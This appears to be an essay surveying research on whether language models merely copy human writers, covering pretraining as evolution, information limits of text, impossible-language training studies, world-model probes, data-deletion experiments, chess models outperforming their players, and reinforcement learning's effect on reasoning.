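The linguists Marc van Oostendorp and Roberta D'Alessandro argue in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* that pretraining is closer to the evolution of a species, and that it is a mistake to treat it as the model's childhood, as all these comparisons do. In their analogy, the random starting weights provide variation, each update is like a small mutation, and the pressure to predict text takes the place of natural selection. The network's design serves as a "digital genome" that limits what can develop.

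They also say that a person would need 2,855 years to read GPT-3's training text, a span they consider closer to the timescale of evolution than to a childhood. Their figure is correct for someone who reads 200 tokens a minute without stopping.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who was on OpenAI's founding team, expressed a similar idea in October 2025 when responding to Sutton's interview with Patel. "Pretraining is our crappy evolution," he wrote in a post that MarketNews reprints. He meant that pretraining helps with what engineers call the cold start problem. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution has already set up its brain, but a network with random weights that had to learn to run by trial and error would only twitch. Developers won't rerun evolution, but they have huge numbers of internet documents, and training on those gives a network a usable starting point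 for reinforcement learning.

The analogy has limits. Mutations occur regardless of whether they help, whereas the training program calculates which direction to move each weight. Training also involves only one network, not a population of competitors. And a model goes through fewer generations of selection than the whole history of life, contrary to what Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro say. Bacteria dividing once a day for three billion years would have had about a trillion generations, while a model gets billions of updates at most.

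Evolution and pretraining also pass on different things. The human genome has about three billion letters and has to specify a whole body, while GPT-3 has 175 billion weights that can store facts no child is born knowing, such as the capital of France. Pretraining therefore provides some of what children get from evolution and some of what they learn at school.

The evolution analogy still helps identify which kinds of learning to compare. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes an outer algorithm from the inner algorithm it edits. In people, the outer algorithm is natural selection and the inner one is the brain's, which includes childhood learning. If pretraining is a language model's outer algorithm, then the counterpart to childhood learning happens after pretraining, when the model picks up something new from a few examples in a prompt.

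Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro predict that a trained model would learn an unfamiliar human language from fairly little data, but struggle with an invented language that breaks the rules all human languages share. They present this as a test that somebody could run.

If they are right about pretraining, empiricists can no longer cite a finished model as proof that a general learner can acquire grammar from experience, because pretraining would have given the model the equivalent of an innate endowment. Karpathy wrote that language models may be to animals as planes are to birds, and Kodner and colleagues use the same comparison to argue that models reveal little about how people acquire language.

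Nativists would also no longer have a fair complaint about the data gap, because it compares a model's training, which has to cover both evolution and education, with a child's education alone. A fair count would have to include what human ancestors went through over millions of years, and nobody knows how to express that in tokens.

Even if pretraining is a kind of evolution, the copying argument would still hold in a slightly different form, because minds that had already evolved produced the text used in pretraining. Human ancestors evolved the ability to use language without any text to predict, while models, as van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro note, have to survive in a "world" that already consists of language.

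### Who did the first speakers copy?

Children learn to speak from their parents, who learned from their own parents. But there was a time when nobody spoke, so copying alone can't explain how people came to speak.

Inferential reconstruction doesn't solve this problem. Tooby and Cosmides define the culture that people learn from each other as ideas that exist "originally in at least one mind" before others reconstruct them, so something else has to explain how the first mind got them. Steven Pinker, another evolutionary psychologist, made the same complaint in a passage that Boyd and Richerson quote, saying that theories of cultural transmission explain how ideas become popular, "but not where ideas come from".

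The chain can begin with people who had only part of the ability. Boyd and Richerson argue that languages, tools and institutions usually build up in many small steps, with no one person contributing more than a small part. The magnetic compass began as a polished spoon that Chinese diviners placed on a smooth surface, and sailors in China and Europe improved it over centuries. Language could have grown in a similar way, with no first fluent speaker, but each improvement still had to come from somebody who had not copied it.

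Nativists attribute the ability to make such improvements largely to specialized mechanisms that natural selection built. Empiricists can attribute it to general learning from experience, helped by what earlier generations had worked out. Either explanation could be true of a particular ability, but copying cannot replace either.

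## What does text carry about the world, and what about its writers?

People who say that language models learned from minds usually mean that the models did not learn from the world. But the writers lived in the world and learned a great deal from it. Suppose it rains in Lisbon. A woman there gets wet and complains about it on her blog, and a model later trains on the post. The model has picked up something about the weather in Lisbon, though only because she noticed it and chose to mention it. The information took this route:

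world → writers → text → model

*The Cave Allegory Revisited* illustrates the route by adding a second, deeper cave to Plato's allegory, from which Levine took his title. A language model sits in the deeper cave, where it can hear Plato's prisoners talk but cannot see the shadows. It still learns about the outside because this helps it predict the conversation, but the prisoners are closer and their habits of speech are easier to learn. The prisoners also talk about Middle-earth. They can tell this fiction from reports because they never see the shadow of a dragon, but the model has only their words.

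### How much gets through?

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, limits what a model can learn this way. It measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. One bit settles a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The data-processing inequality is a theorem about chains like the one above:

information(world; model) ≤ information(world; text) ≤ information(world; writers)

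Here information(A; B) means the number of bits that B reveals about A. Later processing can't restore information that an earlier step lost. If everyone who wrote about a battle left out how many horses died and gave no clues to the number, no model can learn it from their writing.

The theorem assumes that each step gets its information about the world only from the step before it. A model that also trains on photographs, or that runs programs and gets a reward when they work, has other sources, so the text no longer limits what it can learn about the world. "Text" also has to mean the whole collection, including clues that writers left by accident. For example, someone who uses an old-fashioned spelling reveals roughly when they lived, even if they never give a date.

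The limit applies to information, not to what somebody can compute from it. A text that contains the number 8,051 also determines its prime factors, because 83 and 97 are the only primes that multiply to give it. A model that works them out gains no information in the technical sense, but it may have an answer that the writer didn't.

A small example shows what the chain can lose. Take a yes-or-no fact, with both answers equally likely at first, and a source that is right with probability p whichever answer is true. The source provides this much information:

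information = 1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A source that is always right provides one bit, and a coin toss provides none. A writer who is right 90% of the time has about 0.53 bits. Now suppose that the text records the writer's belief correctly only 90% of the time, because people make slips, joke and lie. The text is right if both steps go right or if both go wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

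At 82% accuracy, the text carries only 0.32 bits about the fact but 0.53 bits about what the writer believed. By the theorem, text in any chain of this kind can't carry more information about the fact than about the writer's belief.

A model with several writers can know more than any one of them. Suppose three writers are each right 90% of the time, make their mistakes independently, and have their beliefs recorded without error. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

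0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

So the majority is right 97.2% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, because the three texts together carry about 0.86 bits, more than any single writer had. Even if each text were only 82% reliable, as before, the majority would be right 91.4% of the time. But pretraining also rewards a model for predicting the writers' mistakes, so it takes experiments to find out when models outperform their sources.

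The calculation depends heavily on the writers being independent. If two of them copied the third, their agreement adds nothing and the majority is right only 90% of the time. Boyd and Richerson give a reason to expect a lot of copying. They argue that when people can't easily tell which belief is best, natural selection favours imitating others and putting little trust in one's own experience. Anyone can see that a boat leaks, but it's much harder to see what causes malaria or whether witchcraft works. A thousand old texts that agree about the cause of malaria may therefore be little better evidence than one.

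### Who put the structure there?

According to the copying argument, the text owes its structure to evolved minds. This fits well with Pinker's view that the ingenuity of a cultural product comes from the mental work of the people who invent it. On his view, a symphony comes from a composer's mind, not from the gradual spread of slightly better melodies. Boyd and Richerson compare culture, as Pinker sees it, to a library where librarians decide which books to keep, but anyone who wants to understand a plot has to study the author.

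Boyd and Richerson accept this for simple inventions, such as a new knot, but not for a kayak. Arctic hunters built kayaks that sometimes weighed less than 15 kilograms and could still cross rough, freezing seas. A builder has to choose the shape of the frame, the way to join its parts, the kind of animal skin and the season for collecting it, and there are far too many combinations for one person to try. A young hunter could only copy the boats he saw, perhaps with a modification or two. Over at least 80 generations, people kept the designs that worked. The compass improved in a similar way, and its makers eventually learned to place iron balls beside it to cancel out the ship's magnetism.

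Much of a kayak's structure therefore comes from the sea, because bad designs sank. Boyd and Richerson say that nobody has an evolved "kayak module". People do need an evolved ability to judge that a floating boat is better than a sinking one, and some prior understanding of materials and tools. But a manual on building kayaks contains a great deal of information that came from neither natural selection nor any one person.

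This makes the copying argument stronger for some subjects than for others. If nativists are right about jealousy, much of the structure of a novel about a jealous husband comes from an evolved mechanism that author and readers share. The kayak manual comes less from such mechanisms and more from centuries of trial and error. A model that learns from the manual is still copying people, but it is largely copying their record of how boats behave.

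Even an accurate record leaves most things out. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, points out that *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, while 30 seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5. Language is this compact because it encodes "exactly the facts that we care about" and drops other details. Rothschild thinks this is why models trained on text reason about so many subjects while models trained on video struggle to continue a scene sensibly. Levine explained the same contrast by arguing that text lets a model copy the workings of the mind. Rothschild's explanation requires only that people had already picked out what matters, but it still attributes a large part of the models' success to the writers.

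### Languages have to be learnable

Languages are cultural products too, passed down through generations of children, so features that children found hard to learn were less likely to survive. Word order provides some evidence of this. Experiments cited by Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, found that people more easily learn phrases with all the modifiers on one side of the noun, like "three red cups", than phrases that split them around the noun, like "three cups red". This is only a tendency, since French puts numbers before the noun and most adjectives after it. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, mention other influences on languages, including historical accidents and the need to communicate efficiently.

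If people shaped languages to suit human learners, the languages themselves make a language model's task easier, apart from anything its designers did. How much easier depends on whether the same things are easy for models and people to learn. Chomsky and several colleagues have claimed that they aren't, and that language models learn "impossible" languages, which no child could acquire, just as readily as real ones.

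Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this claim by altering English. In one version they put the words of every sentence in random order. In another they rearranged all sentences with the same number of tokens in the same way. They also reversed all or part of each sentence. In a version called WordHop, they replaced the ending of a present-tense verb with a marker four words later, so "He cleans the bookshelf with glee" became "He clean the bookshelf with glee S". Human grammars don't seem to contain rules that count words like this.

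They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, five times on each version, and measured perplexity. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average, so lower is better. Ordinary English had lower perplexity than all the shuffled languages throughout training. Random order was the hardest to learn, followed by the fixed orders. Reversed English was much closer to its control version, and WordHop differed very little from its own. More detailed tests showed, however, that the models predicted the marker better when it came right after the verb.

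Kallini and colleagues suggest that the models learned English more easily because it tends to keep words that help predict each other close together. A system that predicts one token at a time benefits from this even without an innate grammar, and a person who hears one word at a time might too.

Critics have disputed nearly every part of this result. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the difficult versions were difficult for uninteresting reasons. Random order has no pattern to learn, and a different order for each sentence length amounts to many languages in one. They also stress that the models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects that the WordHop test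 compares a distant marker with an adjacent one, because the control version puts the marker immediately after the verb. Hunter argues that a proper test would compare counting with a rule based on grammatical structure, such as "put the marker after the object". People may also learn a simple counting rule in an experiment, Hunter adds, so the test should show which kind of rule a learner finds easier.

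Linguists also have no agreed list of impossible languages, as Kallini and colleagues acknowledge. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects that their ranking from less to more impossible is arbitrary without a theory to explain it.

Later experiments used more languages, with mixed results. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 12 languages and found that it learned each one better than its shuffled or reversed versions, except for one altered version of Italian, which it learned about as well as the original. But some altered versions of English were easier for it to learn than real Russian, Turkish or Arabic. Ziv and colleagues made six alterations to each of nine languages and found that GPT-2 usually learned the original and altered versions equally easily, and sometimes learned the altered version more easily.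 By contrast, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a final loss of 1.81 for reversed English and 0.83 for ordinary English, but from only one training run each.

Larger models seem to care less about word order. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, measured how much higher a model's perplexity was on an altered language than on its control:

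| Alteration | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker four words after the verb | 33% | 13% | 1% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Random order | 84% | 92% | 39% |

The larger models had an advantage because they had already trained on huge amounts of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues trained them further on the altered languages. They mostly had to learn how to unscramble a language they had already learned, whereas a child whose first language was WordHop would have no earlier language to build on.

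The information measure helps explain the table. Reversed English contains exactly as much information about the world as ordinary English, because anyone who knows the rule can undo the reversal. If a model learns less from reversed English, the cause must be in the model. Random order destroys information, because no rule can recover who bit whom from "bit dog man the the". The gap for random order did not close as models grew within the Llama and Qwen families.

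These studies create a problem for defenders of language models, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Good models of human language should be biased toward languages that people can learn, but they must not have a built-in bias toward human grammar if they are to count as evidence against nativism. Models can meet both requirements only if their bias comes from something more general, such as a tendency to keep related words close together.

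For the copying argument, the results suggest that human-friendly grammar gives language models fairly little help, and that they can do without much of it, at least once they are large. But even the strangest of these languages kept the English vocabulary, which already divides the world into categories such as cups, debts and cousins.

### Colours and sounds

Researchers have also tested how well models trained on text can judge things they have never perceived. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli from written descriptions. Colours were given as the six-character codes used in web design. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness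 and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the sounds of instruments, where 1 would be a perfect match. The human ratings for pitch and consonants were new, so the models could not have memorised them.

The colour ratings mainly reflect human perception. Wavelengths of visible light lie along a line from red to violet, but people see violet as similar to red, so the colours they perceive form a wheel. GPT-4's ratings formed the same wheel. The pitch ratings reflect both the world and the listener. The models rated notes an octave apart as especially similar. An octave is a physical doubling of frequency, but the similarity is something that listeners hear. The models may also have learned about octaves from books on music, and octaves came up in GPT-4's explanations of its ratings.

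Colour names showed the writers' influence most clearly. Russian has separate basic words for darker blue (*sínij*) and lighter blue (*golubój*). When Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same colour codes in English and in Russian, it divided the blues differently in Russian, roughly as Russian speakers do. The colours were identical, so the difference must have come from the people who wrote in each language.

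GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but its improvement over the older models was no larger for colour than for pitch, which suggests that better training on text explains most of it. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) similarly found that GPT-4o, which handles more types of input, was no closer than GPT-4 to people's ratings of how strongly they experience words through each sense. But models trained only on text match human ratings of words best on features that don't involve the senses or movement, according to research cited in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025).

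### Cities and dates

The position of a city doesn't depend on how anyone perceives it. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Meta's Llama-2 models. They entered place names, recorded the activity inside the network and fitted a probe, a simple formula that predicts latitude and longitude from that activity. They tested the probe on places that weren't used to fit it and measured its success by R², where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

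With the largest model, the probe scored 0.91 on places around the world and 0.84 on the years historical figures died. It scored only 0.36 on places within New York City, most of which are fairly obscure, so people write much less about them.

Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had "basic ingredients of a world model". But they noted that a network might record only which country a place is in, and the probe itself could then learn where the countries are. When they withheld a whole country from the probe, its average error more than doubled, though it remained well below chance level.

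Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, examined this problem by repeating the analysis with something much simpler than a language model. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to appear with. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name, and also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. The following results are for the places and people that had such an article vector:

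| What the probe used | R² for latitude / longitude | Typical error for places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors come close to the language models, and for year of death they roughly equal Llama-2. High scores are also less impressive than they look, because a guess that puts every place at the average position of its correct country scores at least 0.96. Within a country, every method ordered places poorly, although Llama-2 did best. When Barenholtz withheld entire continents, every method did worse than guessing the average.

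The vectors for eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those for western places to the names of American universities. Spelling is a habit of writers, but it is related to longitude because of where people use British English. A model can therefore learn a fact about the world, such as a place's longitude, from writers' habits, even if no one has written that fact down.

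Text clearly carries information about where places are, and models learn it. It is less clear that they arrange it as a map. Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons that track location and tested their effects by intervening in the network. Barenholtz's comparison does not cover these findings.

### A world without observers

In all these cases, people had seen the colours or visited the cities before they wrote about them. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard, computer scientists at MIT, instead used a simulated world that nobody had to observe. MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* describes how they trained a small model on programs that solved more than a million random puzzles by steering a robot around a grid. The training data included the robot's instructions but not its resulting movements. After training, 92.4% of the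 programs the model wrote were correct, and a probe could read the robot's movements from the network's internal activity.

The probe might have been following the instructions itself. Jin and Rinard therefore trained a second probe in a "Bizarro World" where the instructions had different meanings, so that "up" meant "down". If the network had stored only the instructions, the second probe should have done just as well. It did worse, so the network must have represented something about the instructions' original meanings. Rinard said the experiments could not show whether the model used this representation to solve the puzzles.

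This is the best evidence here that predicting text can teach a model about what the text describes, not only about its writers. But the robot's world is tiny, and each program fully determines what happens in it. In The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), Benjamin Spiegel makes the same point about an experiment in which researchers read the state of an Othello board from inside a model trained on lists of moves. The moves determine the board exactly, whereas a description of a kitchen leaves out most of what is there. Spiegel also argues that a model could reject "The fridge is in the apple" by learning which nouns go with which phrases, without knowing anything about size.

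Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found evidence that models sometimes rely on such associations. They compared sentences about impossible events with sentences about unlikely ones. Under some conditions, every model they tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did worse than chance. For example, models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer". An explorer could write a ticket and a brake could not, but people mention brakes much more often than explorers when they write about cars.

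## Do language models only copy what people have written?

Critics often say that language models only reproduce patterns they have memorised. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object that these critics often provide no evidence of how much a model relies on memory. They add that people rely on memory too, even for tasks that look like reasoning.

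Researchers can get some of the missing evidence by deleting something from the training text and seeing whether a model learns it anyway. They can also look for cases where a model does better than the people it learned from, or finds something that nobody had written down.

### Deleting the examples

Warstadt and Bowman describe an experiment by the Holy Roman Emperor Frederick II, who had children raised without any language to find out which one they would know from birth. Researchers cannot ethically repeat that experiment, but they can choose what to withhold from a language model. Warstadt and Bowman give the example "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", which has three nested clauses. A model that had never seen a sentence with that structure might still prefer the correct "lives" to "live".

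We learn more from such an experiment when the model succeeds than when it fails. A model trained only on text lacks sight, touch and conversation. If it succeeds without them, and without far more text than a child hears, a child with the same general learning ability should succeed too. If it fails, the reason might be the deleted sentences, or that the model has never seen a lawyer or a girl. Even success wouldn't show that people lack the innate knowledge, because a child born with useful knowledge is better off than one who has to learn it.

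Misra and Mahowald ran an experiment of this kind in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024), using phrases like "a beautiful five days". The phrase is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and the usual order is "five beautiful days". They found 2,448 sentences with this construction in a training collection of 100 million words, about 0.02% of the sentences. They replaced all of them with an equal amount of other text and trained small transformers from scratch.

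The test used 2,027 phrases that people had rated clearly acceptable and that did not appear in the training text. Each came with four damaged versions. For "a beautiful five days", these would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A model got credit only if it scored the good phrase above all four, after adjusting for how common the individual words were.

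| Training text | Correct |
|---|---|
| With all 2,448 examples | about 70% |
| With the examples deleted | 47% |
| With the examples reordered, as in "five beautiful a days" | about 43% |
| With all examples, but a simple model that sees only the last few words | 0% |

Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which assumes the four comparisons are independent and a random guess has a 50% chance of being right on each. A model that ranked the five versions at random would put the right one first 20% of the time, and the 47% result is well above that too.

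The researchers' search program might have missed some examples, so they checked whether a few stray ones could explain the result. They replaced 300 of the examples with a scrambled word order to see whether the models would learn it, and the scores hardly changed. Scrambled orders were also hard for the models to learn in general. Models trained on the "five beautiful a days" order scored only 37% when tested on it, lower than other models scored on the real construction without training on it.

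So something else in the text must have helped. Misra and Mahowald thought it might be phrases like "a few days", where "a" also goes with a plural noun, and sentences like "Five miles is a long way to go", where a plural counts as one thing. When they deleted these too, the models gave the unseen construction a 36.5% lower probability on average. Deleting phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, and deleting a much larger random set of sentences had less effect than deleting the suspected phrases and sentences. The models also learned some finer restrictions. People reject "a blue five pencils", and models trained without the construction also gave lower probabilities to adjectives like "blue" in it.

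Misra and Mahowald conclude that a general learner can master a rare construction by generalising from more common ones. They add that this is compatible with Chomsky's early view that rare constructions derive from more frequent ones.

### How far does generalisation reach?

Other researchers have tried the method on different parts of grammar, with less uniform results. English speakers can say "gave the dog a bone" or "gave a bone to the dog", and they tend to put the shorter phrase first. *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (2025) reports that models developed preferences about length even when they had seen no sentences of either type, though direct examples also affected their preferences.

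Misra and Mahowald had to guess which sentences might help. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead used influence functions to estimate how much each training sentence contributed to a model's answers. For each of 15 points of English grammar, they set aside the direct examples and picked the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the text. One of these was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It helped with a much more complex test sentence about "a lot of patients who can sell some couch", which required "themselves" instead of "itself".

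They then trained new models without the 60,000 sentences and compared them with models trained without 60,000 random sentences of matching length and similar vocabulary. Removing the influential sentences lowered scores more on all 15 points of grammar, by an extra 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Five of the 15 had enough direct examples to remove 60,000 of those instead, and this lowered scores less than removing the indirect ones. The largest drops were mostly in grammar that the models had barely learned in the first place, so they may reflect the test's artificial sentences more than English.

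*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found much less evidence that models generalise. The researchers deleted direct examples of four grammatical patterns from the training data, then trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The larger models' scores on three of the four patterns fell roughly to chance or below. For words like "anymore", which normally need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore"), the largest model's score dropped from 86% to 54%; guessing would give 50%. The exception was the pattern that allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars", and the researchers suspect their filter missed some examples of it.

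Both findings can be right. Sindlinger and colleagues chose patterns that seemed to depend on particular examples, while "a beautiful five days" resembles many other phrases in ordinary English. Models seem to generalise well only when the remaining text contains something similar enough.

A model's success after relevant text is deleted can also be misleading. Sindlinger and colleagues ran a similar test on facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital, by deleting the sentences that mentioned both names and many that mentioned only one. The score of a model trained on Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. But the model was choosing from a list of candidates, and earlier research had found that models get some facts right by defaulting to a likely answer. Deletion even helped in some cases, such as when removing "Warsaw" from the text eliminated a competing answer to "Prague"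 for the capital of the Czech Republic.

English speakers say "He made the rabbit disappear", not "He disappeared the rabbit", and one theory is that hearing the correct form teaches children to avoid the other. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) tested this by removing sentences with the correct form from the speech to children used to train language models. Models trained without these sentences assigned the wrong form a lower probability than models trained with them. The correct sentences had apparently taught the models that the two forms were similar. This failure is hard to explain as repetition, because adults rarely say "He disappeared the rabbit".

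### The remaining text is still human

These experiments rule out the simplest version of copying, in which a model repeats phrases it has seen. Futrell and Mahowald liken the idea that a system trained on strings of words can represent only strings to the idea that people, who learn language from sound, can represent only patterns of sound. A learner can form rules more abstract than its evidence, and the models in these studies evidently did.

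However, the copying argument doesn't depend on repetition. Deleting 2,448 sentences left millions of others, all written by people who already knew English. Someone who says "Five miles is a long way to go" is treating a plural as a single quantity. If that habit comes from innate structure, as a nativist might suppose, the structure shaped this sentence as much as it shaped "a beautiful five days". Even if an experimenter replaces every sentence that uses one construction, the model still learns from other products of the same grammar.

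The experiments therefore count against nativists who say a learner needs particular sentences, but not against those who say it needs sentences from minds like ours.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

If models only reproduced what people do, they should be no better than the people they learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence* using chess, where ratings measure skill fairly precisely. They trained models to predict the next character in records of games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated below a certain limit. They never gave the models the rules or a view of the board. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

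A model trained on the games of players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1500, as did one trained on the games of players rated up to 1300. Both were clearly stronger than any player in their training data.

The improvement came from a setting called temperature, which controls how a model chooses among its predictions:

adjusted probability of a move ∝ (original probability)^(1 / temperature)

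Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, while 30% make one blunder and 30% make another. At a temperature of 1, the model imitates the players and chooses the best move 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results to add up to one. The model then chooses the best move about 90% of the time, because the low temperature in effect takes a vote among the players.

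Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, a model cannot outperform its best teacher at a temperature of 1. At that temperature it plays like a random mixture of its teachers, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best teacher's. In the actual games, too, the models outperformed their teachers only at low temperatures. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions, presumably the ones where a weak player is likely to make a mistake that loses the game.

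Voting helps only if people make different mistakes. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that random errors don't explain the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. The stronger players mostly share the same gaps in knowledge.

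*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed how powerful voting can be by simulating 100 people who wrote about a fictional world. Each writer was right about only 20% of the facts, yet a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. The writers' errors were random, so on a typical question about 20 writers agreed on the right answer and the other 80 were scattered over many wrong ones.

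People often have the same misconceptions, and a vote among them then gives the wrong answer. Abreu and colleagues point out that a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model that reproduces what is usually written on each subject will tend to match the specialists. It can then answer more questions correctly than any one person could, although someone already knew each answer.

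They also describe a way to get an answer that nobody knew. Suppose one writer knows who the mayor of a town married, and another knows where that person was born. Neither can say where the mayor's spouse was born, but a model that has learned from both might combine the two facts. This is a modest kind of discovery, and it goes beyond copying in a way that voting does not, because in the chess experiment at least some of the players would probably have found most of the good moves. Zhang and colleagues say their result is no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

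### A proof that went against expert opinion

Mathematics provides better evidence on that point. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten grid of points spaced one unit apart has 180 such pairs, slightly fewer than two per point.

A finer grid gives more pairs per point. With a spacing of one fifth of a unit, two points are one unit apart if they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps across and four steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Counting every direction, a point in the middle of a large grid has 12 others exactly one unit away, which gives almost six pairs per point. Other spacings give more, and the number of pairs per point can grow without limit as the grid gets larger, though extremely slowly. Mathematicians came to believe that no arrangement could do much better.

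In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved them wrong. As OpenAI explains, the model found an infinite family of arrangements with a "polynomial improvement" over the grids. As the number of points n grows, the number of pairs in these arrangements grows at least as fast as n^(1 + δ), for some fixed δ greater than zero. In the grids, the number of pairs eventually falls below any such rate, however small δ is. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

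Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, who called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics", and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who found it "exciting in itself". The result is one of a series, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes mathematicians trying to work out why AI has done so well on the thousands of questions Erdős left.

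The model could not have copied this result from its training text, because nobody had found it before. Most mathematicians mistakenly believed in the grids, so a vote among them would have favoured the grids too, and a model that only predicted what an expert would write should have repeated the mistake.

OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, so it presumably learned from a wide range of human writing, including a lot of mathematics. Outsiders can't search its training text for the ideas it combined, because the model isn't public. But mathematicians could follow and check the proof, so the proof used concepts and standards of argument that people already had.

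Whether this counts against the copying argument depends on how we describe the ability. No writer had the ability to solve the unit distance problem, so the model can't have got it from them, but plenty of writers could reason mathematically and did so in their writing. When a mathematician proves a new theorem, we normally call her proof original even though she learned the subject from textbooks. It seems fair to say the same of the model's solution, although, as with counting, this doesn't show that the model could have invented the subject.

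### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reasoning models don't learn from text alone. After pretraining, they usually go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes an attempt and gets a reward if, for example, its final answer is right or its code passes a set of tests. Researchers disagree about how much this training adds.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it mostly brings out what a model could already do. They compared base models, which had not had this training, with versions of the same models that had. Their measure is called pass@k. A model gets k attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, then:

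pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. Now suppose reinforcement learning makes the model solve 70% of the problems every time and the other 30% never. Its pass@1 rises to 70%, but its pass@256 falls to 70%.

Yue and colleagues found a less extreme form of this pattern on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models were better when they had one attempt or a few, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models also already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. The training seemed to make good solutions more frequent without creating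 new ones.

Guessing doesn't explain much of the result, although a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 of the hardest, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The trained model had also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23.

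A more serious difficulty is deciding when a model can already do something. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that their base models succeeded within a realistic number of attempts, which is true for the problems they used but may not hold for longer ones. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a base model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about one in 10³⁰. If training raises the success rate to 99% per step, the chance becomes about 37%. Even if the training only made existing steps more reliable, the model can now produce a proof that in practice it would never have produced before.

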